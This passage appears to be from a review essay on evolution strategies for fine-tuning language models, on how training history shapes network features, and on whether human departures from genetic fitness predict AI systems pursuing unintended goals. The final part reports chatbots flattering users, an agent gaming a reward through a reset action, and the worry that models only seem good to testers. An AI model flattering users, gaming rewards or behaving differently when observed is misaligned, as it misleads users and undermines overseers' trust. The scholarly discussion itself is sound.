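The experiment used a model with about 4 billion weights, 30 offspring and a step size of 0.00075. The formula predicts that the weights will move a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. At the same two stages of training, GRPO had moved the weights only 1.0 and 1.8.

Most of this movement doesn't affect the reward, so how far a model's weights move is a poor guide to how much its abilities have changed. Although the two finished models were far apart, Hoy and colleagues found no region of bad performance between them. When they mixed the models' weights in several proportions, the mixtures performed about as well as the originals or better.

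To look for forgetting, they trained the model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn. With 300 rounds per task, ES scored higher than GRPO on each task alone but lost much of what it had learned earlier in the sequence. With 100 rounds it was comparatively stable. The effects on other abilities went in both directions:

| Test | Original model | After ES, 100 rounds per task | After GRPO |
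|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that moving a model's weights a long way has to cause forgetting. In four models, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet performance on tasks outside the training set generally held up. When they undid the smallest weight changes, which were most of the changes, the models kept most of their gains on the training task. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set.

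Overfitting may be part of the explanation, but Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 examples per task and found that the number of rounds mattered. Once a model has learned its task, further rounds help little, but the random movement continues. This would fit the HellaSwag scores, which kept falling after Countdown accuracy levelled off. Repeating that experiment with thousands of problems, and comparing the models after equal numbers of rounds, would help separate the two explanations.

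### One attempt or thirty-two

Ba and colleagues found another difference, which depends on how many attempts a model gets. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each 40% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first model does better, averaging 50% against 40%. With 32 attempts per problem, the second model will almost certainly solve both, while the first will still solve only one.

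GRPO tended to make models more like the first of these, and ES more like the second. After training on school mathematics, a Llama model with 3 billion weights had these averages over six tests:

| Version of the model | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| ES | 45.9% | 80.4% |

The gain from ES did not appear in every model. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, ES barely changed the score for 32 attempts, from 83.0% to 83.1%, and slightly lowered the score for one attempt. GRPO lowered the score for 32 attempts to 81.5%.

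The researchers begin their explanation with the variety among the offspring. If one offspring solves a problem with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, asking each once gives an 84% chance of at least one correct answer, compared with 75% for asking a single model with probability 0.5 twice. But training ends with one parent, not a group of offspring, so the parent has to keep some of this benefit in its own answers. Ba and colleagues prove that it can do so under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't establish that those conditions caused the results.

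### Populations of 30 and of a million

Generating a separate random number for every weight in every offspring is slow. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster method, EGGROLL, which builds each random change from small matrices, much as LoRA does. The parent's update can still be complex because it adds up many different simple changes. EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for large populations of models with billions of weights.

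Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies, with populations of up to 1,048,576, to pretrain a small language model without gradients. The model calculated only with whole numbers, which makes ordinary gradient training difficult. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with SGD. This shows that pretraining with evolution strategies is possible at a small scale, but the two models had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't establish which training method is better.

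In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) independently analysed the shortcut and found that, in a simplified model, it adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance for tables 4,096 weights wide. They also halved the number of evaluations for each random direction. Given equal time, their version did better than the original in 11 of 14 fine-tuning tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, and was never significantly worse.

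Pretraining seems to need large populations, but fine-tuning does not. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need smaller populations. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. This is surprising, because a smaller proportion of a random change is useful when the change is spread over more weights.

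Sarkar and colleagues prove that ES approaches the gradient if mutations shrink faster than 1/√d as models grow, where d is the number of weights. This resembles the earlier result for small mutations under a keep-or-reject rule. For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, while Qiu and colleagues used a mutation size of 0.001, about 80 times larger. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't establish exactly what happens at one setting, but mutations this large can damage every offspring.

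### A parent that improves while every offspring is worse

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab counted how many offspring scored higher than their parent during training. They trained language models on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, and an image classifier with 60,000 weights on handwritten digits. At first, many offspring beat the parent. Partway through training, the proportion fell to zero or nearly zero, yet the parent kept improving.

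For example, suppose a parent scores 60. Each offspring loses 10 points because its random changes disrupt the network, and gains or loses 1 point depending on whether those changes also move it in a useful direction. Four offspring score 51, 49, 51 and 49. All are much worse than the parent, but their Z values are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the update still moves the parent in the useful direction.

The update also does much less damage than any of the offspring's changes. The random parts point in unrelated directions, so averaging four of them halves their length. If damage grows with the square of the length, it falls from 10 points to 2.5. The useful part doesn't shrink, because it points the same way in all four terms. A step one fifth as long as this average gains 0.2 points and loses 2.5/25 = 0.1, so the parent's score rises to 60.1. If the program instead used the best offspring's change,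 also cut to one fifth of its length, it would gain 0.2 points and lose 0.4.

With the settings that Dailey and colleagues used on language models, the update is about 1/11 as long as each offspring's change, and by the same rule does about 1/120 of the damage. The update can therefore help even though nearly all of it is random. In a model with 7 billion weights and 30 offspring, the random part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Thirty offspring can be enough because averaging only has to reduce the damage below the gain, not remove the random movement.

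The researchers checked parts of this explanation by trying 300 random directions at different mutation sizes. Directions that did relatively well at a small size also tended to do so at a larger one, even when all the larger changes made the model worse. They also moved the parent along only the best of 30 directions, shortening the step to the usual length. This improved the model, but less than the full update did.

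Smaller mutations produced more offspring that beat the parent, but training made less progress because the differences between offspring were so small that irregularities in the scores hid them. As Cognizant AI Lab's *How Evolution Strategies Can Train Better AI Models from Worse Candidates* (2026) points out, someone who watched only for better offspring could conclude that the search was failing just when the parent was improving.

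### Why this is not survival of the fittest

Early evolution strategies, in the 1960s, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two, so they would make no progress if every offspring were worse. The modern method uses offspring only as measurements for updating the parent, then discards them all, so none has descendants. It also uses bad offspring, by moving the parent's weights in the opposite direction, to a combination that no offspring had.

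Natural selection depends on relative success too. If every newborn carries harmful mutations, those with the least harmful ones still leave more descendants. But the survivors pass on their harmful mutations along with any useful ones, while ES averages out most of the damage before the next round.

ES can be described simply as estimating an uphill direction from noisy measurements, with the noise leaving traces in the weights. Dailey and colleagues call their finding a paradigm shift and say that the mechanism differs from gradient descent. But their mathematical model defines the useful part of each update as movement along the gradient, which suggests that the two methods are more closely related than they claim.

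The best evidence that the choice of optimiser matters comes from three groups outside Cognizant. Each found much larger weight changes under ES than under GRPO, often at similar task scores, and differences in other abilities. The evidence that ES resists reward hacking is weaker, because it comes from the method's developers and covers a single task.

None of this tests how a small genome or a process of development affects a network. In ES, the single parent is the model's full set of weights. Applying ES to the 13 numbers that TinyLoRA trains would be closer to biology, because every change in the model would then have to come from a very short inherited description.

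## Does a model's training history explain its features, as evolution explains an organism's?

Researchers who find an orderly pattern inside a trained network often assume that the network uses it. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, criticised this assumption in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. She argues that anyone who looks only at the finished model can mistake a leftover or side effect of training for something essential, so researchers should check how a pattern arose before they say what it is for.

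Saphra's biological example is the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. Once we know that cuckoos evolved to exploit other birds, the bird appears to have been tricked. Saphra claims only that gradient descent and evolution both leave behind structures whose present form can suggest the wrong explanation, not that gradient descent is literally evolution.

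### Leftovers, by-products and reused parts

Some structures have lost their original function, such as the human tailbone, a remnant of an ancestral tail. Others may never have had one. The chin, for example, may be a by-product of changes in the rest of the face. Biologists call such a by-product a spandrel. Structures can also take on new functions, as when two bones that formed the jaw joint of our distant ancestors became part of the middle ear. Saphra adds that one structure can depend on an earlier one, as a complex eye depends on light-sensing cells, and that structures can compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell comes to rely less on sight.

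When researchers switch off part of a network to find out whether it matters, a part left over from earlier training can look essential. Suppose one part adds 3 to a signal, which was useful early in training, and another part later learns to subtract 3. Together they leave the signal unchanged. But if a researcher switches off only the first part, the signal is wrong by 3 and the network performs badly.

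Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one category of picture. These neurons are probably leftovers, since Ranadive and colleagues found in 2023 that networks need them only for a short time early in training.

### A grammatical pattern that appears suddenly

Earlier researchers had noticed that some attention heads in language models specialise in one grammatical relation. An attention head determines how much a transformer draws on each of the other words when it processes a given word. In "the nurse drank cold coffee", one head might link "coffee" to "cold", and another might link it to "drank". Saphra and her colleagues tested this well-known pattern by training BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*).

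Chen and colleagues trained three models from different random starting weights. They regularly measured how often the best head for each relation picked out the right partner for a word, and how well the model scored on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", than to the ungrammatical one, "These patients do respect himself".

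The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps in every run. The attention pattern appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and the grammar score began to rise sharply soon after.

Comparing finished models would not have revealed the connection between the pattern and grammar. Among 25 BERT models that other researchers had trained, those with more of the pattern were no better at grammar, possibly because a model needs only a certain amount of the pattern. When Chen and colleagues encouraged the pattern, grammar began to improve before the pattern had finished forming.

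### Suppressing the pattern for different lengths of time

To test whether the pattern causes the ability, the researchers changed the loss:

loss = error on missing words + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs. Guessing would score 50% on grammar.

| Treatment of the pattern | Word error, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Word error, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
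|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the pattern constantly made the models considerably worse at grammar, but they still did better than chance, so they must have had some other way of handling part of it. Rewarding the pattern made them much worse at predicting words. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern competes with another strategy, which seems to rely more on distant words and less on grammatical neighbours. When they suppressed the pattern, this other strategy produced its own sudden improvement at about 6,000 steps.

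After 3,000 steps of suppression, the pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and long enough suppression prevented the sudden rise entirely. The researchers got the worst models when they lifted the penalty at around 6,000 steps, while the other strategy was developing.

Only the temporary penalties test whether a model's history matters. A model whose pattern is suppressed throughout training still lacks it at the end, so its poor grammar may reflect that lack rather than its history. After a temporary penalty ends, the model trains on the same loss as an ordinary one, and only their earlier training differs. The short delay made no significant difference to quality by 300,000 steps. Longer delays had larger effects, but the researchers compared the full range of delays only up to about 100,000 steps, so some of those differences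 might also have faded with more training.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also have affected some other mechanism closely tied to the pattern. They add that the sudden changes might disappear with a better architecture or better optimiser settings.

### Following features from the first step

More recent studies track many features at once. A feature is a component of a model's internal activity that corresponds to something in the text, such as plural nouns. To find them, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activity from a large dictionary of components, using only a few at a time. A crosscoder uses one shared dictionary for several versions of a model saved during training, so researchers can see when each feature appears and disappears.

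Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied a crosscoder to 32 saved versions of Pythia, a family of open models that train for 143,000 steps. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Until then, the model had mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at about 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and those that recognise a repeated sequence mostly appeared between 10,000 and 100,000.

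The features behind an ability can also change while the ability remains. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to ignore the singular "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" or the point where they end. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor to the ability at different points in training. Someone who examined only the final model could not know that it had earlier relied on a different mix of features.

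*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) found similar turnover in models of about a billion weights from three families. A Pythia model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Its features kept changing long after that, as detectors for grammatical classes replaced detectors for particular word fragments. In a multilingual model, separate features for different languages merged into shared ones.

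Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much one Pythia feature, which detects "man", affected agreement at three points in training. Of its total effect across the three, 52% came at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. A researcher who looked only at the model at 4 billion tokens could easily have mistaken the feature for a vestige, but it later became important again. These estimates rely on gradients, which the researchers say do not guarantee a causal relationship.

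In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) think a feature's age indicates something about its importance. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, they identified 51 features that stayed recognisable through most of training, 37 of which were already present at step 1,000. Disabling all 51 in the finished model raised the loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for disabling 49 similarly broad features with less stable histories.

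The uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap considerably. The difference was clearer in a model with 410 million weights, at 0.52 against 0.14. But in that model, disabling a group of narrow features that the researchers had expected to matter very little had an effect of 0.24, more than disabling the broad ones with unstable histories. It is also unclear whether a long history makes a feature important, because strong features may just be easier to recognise from one saved version of the model to the next.

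What these features respond to was mostly fixed by step 1,000, but their influence on the model's predictions kept changing. When Stecher and colleagues reset the features' output directions in the finished 160-million-weight model to those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, slightly more than when they disabled the features completely. Blocking the likely survivors at step 1,000 and then continuing training would show whether other features could take their place.

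### Training compared with the growth of an embryo

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compare training with development instead of evolution. They studied a transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. For each head, they estimated whether small changes that harmed the model overall also made particular tokens in a sample of text less likely, which gave 16 numbers for each token. They then used a program called UMAP to draw a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together, much as biologists map an embryo's cells by which genes are active in them.

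The map is long and thin, and the researchers call its layout a "body plan". It thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as tokens that complete a repeated phrase moved to one side. During these steps the model was forming an induction circuit, a set of heads that can predict "cat" after "the" because "the cat" appeared earlier in the text. Tokens for blank spaces formed a separate "spacing fin", ordered roughly by how many spaces came before them. The researchers had not known that the model distinguished spaces in this way.

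Four training runs with different starting weights produced similar maps at similar stages, although the heads that did each job differed between runs. The comparison with embryos is most useful here, because embryos of one species pass through the same stages thanks to a shared genome, and these runs shared an architecture and kind of data. But an embryo follows instructions that selection shaped in earlier generations, whereas training adjusts a model at every step in response to its errors. The model is also tiny, UMAP can distort distances, and the spacing fin probably results largely from how the researchers split text into tokens.

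If every run on the same data produces the same features, the data and the architecture explain those features, and the training history mostly shows how they formed. History explains more when two models with the same data and the same loss differ because of something that happened during training, as seems to have happened after the longer suppressions in BERT.

### Sudden changes in models and in species

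In 1972, the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that many species barely change for millions of years, while new ones arise quickly by geological standards. They called this punctuated equilibrium. In their account, a small population becomes isolated, changes over perhaps tens of thousands of years and later spreads. During the long stable periods, selection can keep a species the same by removing individuals that depart from a form that already works. Biologists still disagree about how common the pattern is and what causes it.

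A single training run has no isolated populations, and in the experiments above the mixture of text stayed the same throughout. A known mechanism for sudden improvement in training is different: two parts may be useful only in combination. Let u and v be the strengths of the two parts, and let the loss be

½(1 − uv)²

The slope for u is −v(1 − uv), so increasing u barely reduces the loss while v is close to zero, and vice versa. If both start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.01, the loss starts at 0.50 and is still about 0.46 after 300 steps. It then falls to about 0.05 by step 500, although the task and the step size haven't changed.

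Induction circuits fit this explanation, because they need one head that tracks the previous token and another that uses its output. The cause of the sudden change in BERT is less clear. Chen and colleagues show that good grammar depends on the attention pattern, but they don't show why the pattern forms so quickly.

In evolution, too, some genes help only in combination, but this is not the standard explanation for punctuated equilibrium. In Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, one of twelve populations began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 30,000 generations in the same conditions. Earlier mutations had made the change possible. This resembles the formation of an induction circuit more than the fossil record does, although the bacteria had to wait for rare mutations, while gradient descent can strengthen both parts at every step.

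Gaps in the record can make gradual change look sudden in both evolution and training, because fossils may be missing and researchers may save a model too rarely. A pass-or-fail test can also hide steady progress. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with continuous scores, and also measured training by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps, and they still found the sudden changes.

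A smooth loss curve can also hide a sudden change. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), which Saphra co-wrote, splits changes in the loss into contributions from different directions of movement in the weights. For one group of examples, in which the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, the total loss fell smoothly but one of these contributions dropped suddenly.

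### Replaying the history

AI researchers can save a model at any step and restart training from there. They can also repeat a run with different random numbers, or change one term in the loss for a set number of steps. Biologists can seldom rerun evolution. Lenski's group can do so with its bacteria because it freezes samples and can revive them, but nobody can do the same with the ancestors of whales.

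Saphra points out that researchers need interventions as well as saved versions to establish causes, but that some simpler claims, such as that a certain neuron responds to a certain property of the text, need no history. Interventions are expensive because each one requires training a model again. The studies of saved versions described here used models of at most 6.9 billion weights, and the retraining experiment used the much smaller BERT. Companies that release larger models usually publish only the finished weights, so outside researchers cannot examine how those models' features arose.

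## Do humans' departures from genetic fitness predict that AI models will pursue unintended goals?

Natural selection spread the genes that left the most copies, but few people plan their lives around copying their genes. They want good food, sex, friends and respect, and many use contraception. Some AI researchers conclude that a model may likewise pursue something other than what its makers trained it to do. The human case shows that such a mismatch is possible. How likely it is in AI depends on why people came to want other things and whether the same causes operate in training.

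### The argument in six steps

Hubinger and colleagues gave people as an example of planners whose goals differ from the measure that selected them. Soares defended the example in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), and he and Yudkowsky built a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around it. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* give the chapter's title as "You Don't Get What You Train For". Put together, the argument has six steps:

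1. Natural selection favoured genes only for their effect on genetic fitness.
2. It produced people, who make plans to get what they want.
3. What people want is mostly not genetic fitness, but things that used to go with it, such as sweetness, sex and status.
4. When conditions changed, people kept pursuing these things even where they no longer served fitness.
5. Training also keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why it scores well.
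6. A capable model will therefore probably pursue things that went with a high score in training, and will keep pursuing them when they no longer match what its makers intended.

Researchers call such a stand-in a proxy. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why selection produced proxies. A squirrel that hid nuts to pass on its genes would need to understand winter, hunger and mating, and how they are connected. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before they could have understood this, so selection produced an urge to bury nuts instead. Our ancestors likewise had to eat before anyone knew what nutrition was. Linking the taste of sugar to an existing sense of pleasure took a much smaller genetic change than creating a concept of healthy food would have.

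Yudkowsky had used the same example in an earlier essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Our taste buds are suited to a world of apples, roast rabbit and frequent hunger, but we now live in one with cheap chocolate. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one once they could make Oreos and Doritos.

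Soares argues that people don't secretly want genetic fitness. He imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with calculations that would serve your genes better, and another to kill you now and turn your atoms into something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept both. People do love their children, but Soares doubts they would stop if the children somehow exchanged their DNA for silicon. Most biologists would probably accept this part of his argument. A commenter on the essay recalls that models in which animals maximise fitness were always a simplification, and that evolutionary psychologists explicitly rejected them for humans in the late 1980s.

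Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how the analogy applies to AI with a program that learns to navigate mazes. It earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so "go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects, a program that had learned the second goal would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. They call this pseudo-alignment, meaning that the learned goal agrees with the reward on the training data but not elsewhere. The cause is the same as for the network that could recognise trees by either shape or colour, because training doesn't distinguish between the two rules.

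Yudkowsky and Soares give the real example of chatbots that flatter their users, even some who are losing touch with reality. They compare this flattery to the squirrel's urge to bury nuts, and add that the training data did not distinguish helping people from getting people to say they had been helped.

A faulty reward may be a simpler explanation for flattery, though. Suppose people rate answers to 1,000 questions, and on 950 of them the most honest answer is also the most pleasing. On the other 50, raters prefer the honest answer 20 times and the pleasing one 30 times. A model that always answers honestly wins approval 970 times, while a model that gives raters whatever they prefer wins it 1,000 times, so training favours the second model.

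In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, outer alignment fails when the reward doesn't match the designers' intention, and inner alignment fails when the model's own goal doesn't match the reward. The red doors are an example of inner failure, as is the human taste for sugar in the analogy with evolution. Flattery may be mostly an outer failure. If so, it is good evidence that training can go wrong, but weak evidence that models acquire proxies the way squirrels did.

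### Rewards that made simulated animals fit

Computer experiments support the claim that selection for fitness alone can produce creatures that pursue something else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed an idea from *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, an earlier paper by three of them. They separated two numbers that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. The reward is what a simulated animal learns to increase. The fitness is what the researchers count at the end of its life. They then looked for

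the reward R that maximises the average of F(a life spent learning from R)

where F is the fitness and the average covers many lives in different environments.

In one experiment, the animal lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. It had to find a closed box, open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. Its fitness was the number of meals it ate. In one version it lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000.

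An animal whose reward is its fitness learns nothing useful in the first half of this life, because nothing it does earns any reward. The best reward functions the search found also rewarded the animal for opening boxes. Young animals with these reward functions spent their time opening empty boxes, which did not increase their fitness at the time. When the food arrived, they already knew how to get it, and over their whole lives they ate more than animals rewarded only for eating.

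The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes another of these tasks, in which animals get hungry and thirsty. Fitness counted only the time an animal spent not being hungry, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat, so the best reward depended on thirst as well. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) points out that Singh and colleagues tested candidate rewards exhaustively instead of evolving them. But they ranked the rewards purely by their results, which resembles natural selection.

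Proxies worked better than fitness as rewards because the animals had short lives and learned slowly by trial and error. For an animal that understood its world perfectly and planned without mistakes, no reward would work better than fitness. The best proxy also depends on the circumstances. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes work by Del Verme and colleagues in which the most useful goals changed with the time an agent had to solve its tasks and with the regularities of its environment.

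These results make the first three steps of the argument more believable, but they are less relevant to the last two. In these experiments, the search set the animals' reward. In language model training, engineers choose the reward and gradient descent adjusts the weights. The experiments are therefore closest to Byrnes's comparison, in which evolution corresponds to the engineers.

Engineers sometimes automate reward design too. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) mentions a system in which language models write reward code and an evolutionary search improves it. On most tasks, its rewards worked better than ones written by experts. The paper also reports that the paper's predecessor tested a reward for staying satisfied within limits, and that the agent gamed it by using a reset action. A reward that usually accompanies success can therefore create a new shortcut.

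### Did selection have a target to miss?

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the first step. In its main example, a breeder who likes light-coloured moths has 100 moths, and 60% of their copies of a colour gene are the light version. She breeds all the moths with two light copies, three quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. In the next generation, the light version makes up 67.5% of the copies. Each light copy leaves 45 copies on average, compared with 32.5 for each dark one.

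These two numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions, and they measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths. She was choosing for colour, not trying to raise fitness. In nature, the traits that best help survival keep changing. When soot blackened English trees, birds found light moths more easily, so dark ones spread, and the light ones recovered after the air became cleaner. The essay concludes that selection never had a single target for people to miss. It favoured traits such as caring for children and sexual jealousy, which people still have. If so, a model whose makers always reward the same thing should be even more likely to keep doing it.

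Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but he doesn't find this reassuring. People feel no duty to natural selection, and he expects an AI would feel no duty to the purposes of its training either.

The moth example also weakens the objection considerably. If selection preserves traits that succeeded without giving creatures the measure of success as a goal, training may do the same. It may, for example, produce skilled flattery when raters enjoy it. The stronger part of the objection is that engineers can apply one standard under many different conditions, and a proxy that accompanies success by coincidence is less likely to survive all of them. For example, a liking for red things would not survive training in mazes with doors of every colour.

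### Counting descendants

By some measures, people have spread their genes successfully. There are more than eight billion of us, far more than there are of any other ape. A commenter on Soares's essay adds that if people ever settled the galaxy, human intelligence would look like an enormous success in spreading genes.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* also questions the most popular example of failure, contraception. People had always limited their families, if necessary by killing or neglecting infants, so contraception did not suddenly cut the link between desire and children. The essay cites the book *Anthropology of Childhood* for the finding that foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. People seem to have inherited a tendency to weigh children against other things, and the modern preference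 for small families may be the same tendency under new conditions.

This makes contraception a weaker example than it first appears, but it doesn't show that people pursue fitness. Someone who could easily raise four children but prefers to raise one and travel will usually leave fewer copies of her genes than a neighbour who raises four. The size of the human population is also a poor measure of fitness, because fitness compares genes within a population. If everyone has twice as many grandchildren, no gene becomes more common relative to the others.

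More importantly, if the argument is right, we should expect a good record so far, because proxies spread by working in the conditions where selection took place. A program that seeks red things will also have a perfect record in mazes where the doors are red. To find out whether it seeks doors or red things, we have to examine its internals or test it in mazes with doors of another color.

### Foxes, dogs and hens

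Engineers choose what to reward, watch the results and change the training, but nobody supervised human evolution. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano therefore argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection. He thought that people bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way. If careful and friendly people kept running the breeding programme, he thought it might keep working until the people being bred were far more capable than present humans.

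Breeding can change temperament. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia with foxes from fur farms. In each generation, he and his colleagues let only the tamest animals breed. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human company, whimpering for attention and licking people as dogs do. After 30 to 35 generations, the figure was 70–80%.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, gives examples of selection that had harmful, unintended results. Researchers who selected for small groups of insects got insects that ate one another's larvae, rather than insects that bred less. Breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

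The optimist replies that such results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about what she is selecting for. The hens' later history supports this. In the 1990s William Muir selected hens by how well their whole cage did, so hens that harmed their neighbours no longer had an advantage. Within a few generations, yearly deaths in the shared cages fell from 68% to about 9%. But Muir could make this change because dead hens are easy to see. By contrast, when breeders gave pugs flat faces, they also gave them trouble breathing, which owners tolerated for generations.

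The optimist adds that training allows much finer control than breeding. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English, but engineers can train a model on billions of examples of the output they want. These detailed examples rule out more possible motives than natural selection did, because it selected genes only by how well they spread.

The pessimist answers that models have only been optimised to seem good to their testers. This is a serious problem for any method based on watching behaviour. The problem is worse with a capable model than with a fox, because a fox can't work out that it is in an experiment and behave differently while the experimenter is there. Engineers can correct the failures they see, so the strength of this objection depends on how many of the important failures they catch in time.

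### Learning what to want

Byrnes's comparison of training to a single lifetime leads to a different objection. In his answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a 2023 question on the forum LessWrong, he acknowledged that a rival school of thought, which includes the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, gives lifetime learning a smaller role. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to that school.

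If Byrnes is right, two gaps separate human desires from genetic fitness. Inborn rewards such as sweetness differ from fitness, and what each person learns to want differs from those rewards. For example, a boy may come to love his grandmother's kitchen for its cakes and still love it when he no longer cares for cake. The first gap is like an engineer choosing a reward that doesn't quite capture what she wants. Only the second is like a model learning to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

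This comparison is more encouraging in some ways. Most children whose parents reward kindness do not grow up to fake it. Humans also value particular people and activities that accompanied reward in their lives, and someone who knew their childhood could usually have guessed many of these. They don't simply pursue whatever triggers their inborn rewards. Many refuse to try heroin, for example, even though they know it is intensely pleasurable.

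But the lifetime comparison does not show that a model will want what its makers intended. Some people become addicted, and some lack sympathy for others despite a kind upbringing. Children are born liking company and approval, which may be why praising them for kindness works. Nobody knows how to build an equivalent into a model, or whether one is necessary. The comparison mainly shifts attention to the choice of reward and what a model learns from it, both of which engineers can study directly.

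### Do the details of the search matter?

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept most of these differences between evolution and training, because they think the conclusion depends only on both processes blindly adjusting something inside a system until its outward behaviour scores well. They write in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that any method of growing a superintelligence would probably run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology.

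The supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* relies on a specific difference between evolution and gradient descent. It argues that the small size of the human genome helped to make people kind. Looking like a good friend was valuable to our ancestors, but the genome had no room for a complete guide to faking it, so genes that made people real friends were a simpler solution. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns in a model, which makes this shortcut less necessary, so the model may learn to talk like a friend without being one.

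The two arguments can both be true, since one concerns whether training will produce the intended goals and the other concerns which goals it will produce if it doesn't. But if the small genome explains our friendliness, it may also explain our taste for sugar, because selection could not give newborns the concept of nutrition. A language model learns what nutrition, honesty and help are from the text it reads in pretraining, before reinforcement learning rewards it for anything. The squirrel's urge to hide nuts arose in the reverse order, with selection acting before any concepts were learned, so Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of proxies in animals applies less well to language models.

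They reply that understanding something is different from wanting it. A model can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk, and what kind people will say without being kind. This is correct, so a model with a perfect concept of helpfulness might still pursue approval. But the outcome depends on which of the model's concepts training connects to its behaviour, and human evolution offers no example of a learner that already had the concepts when its behaviour was being shaped.

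In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist expects neural networks' bias towards simple functions to make unintended goals less likely, because the simplest function that predicts text is probably just a text predictor with no hidden aim. The pessimist points out that companies then apply reinforcement learning to that predictor. The optimist answers that a little reinforcement learning, done in a way that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, only steers abilities the model learned by imitating people. That answer weakens as companies use more reinforcement learning and rely on it for more of a model's abilities.

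### Experiments on trained networks

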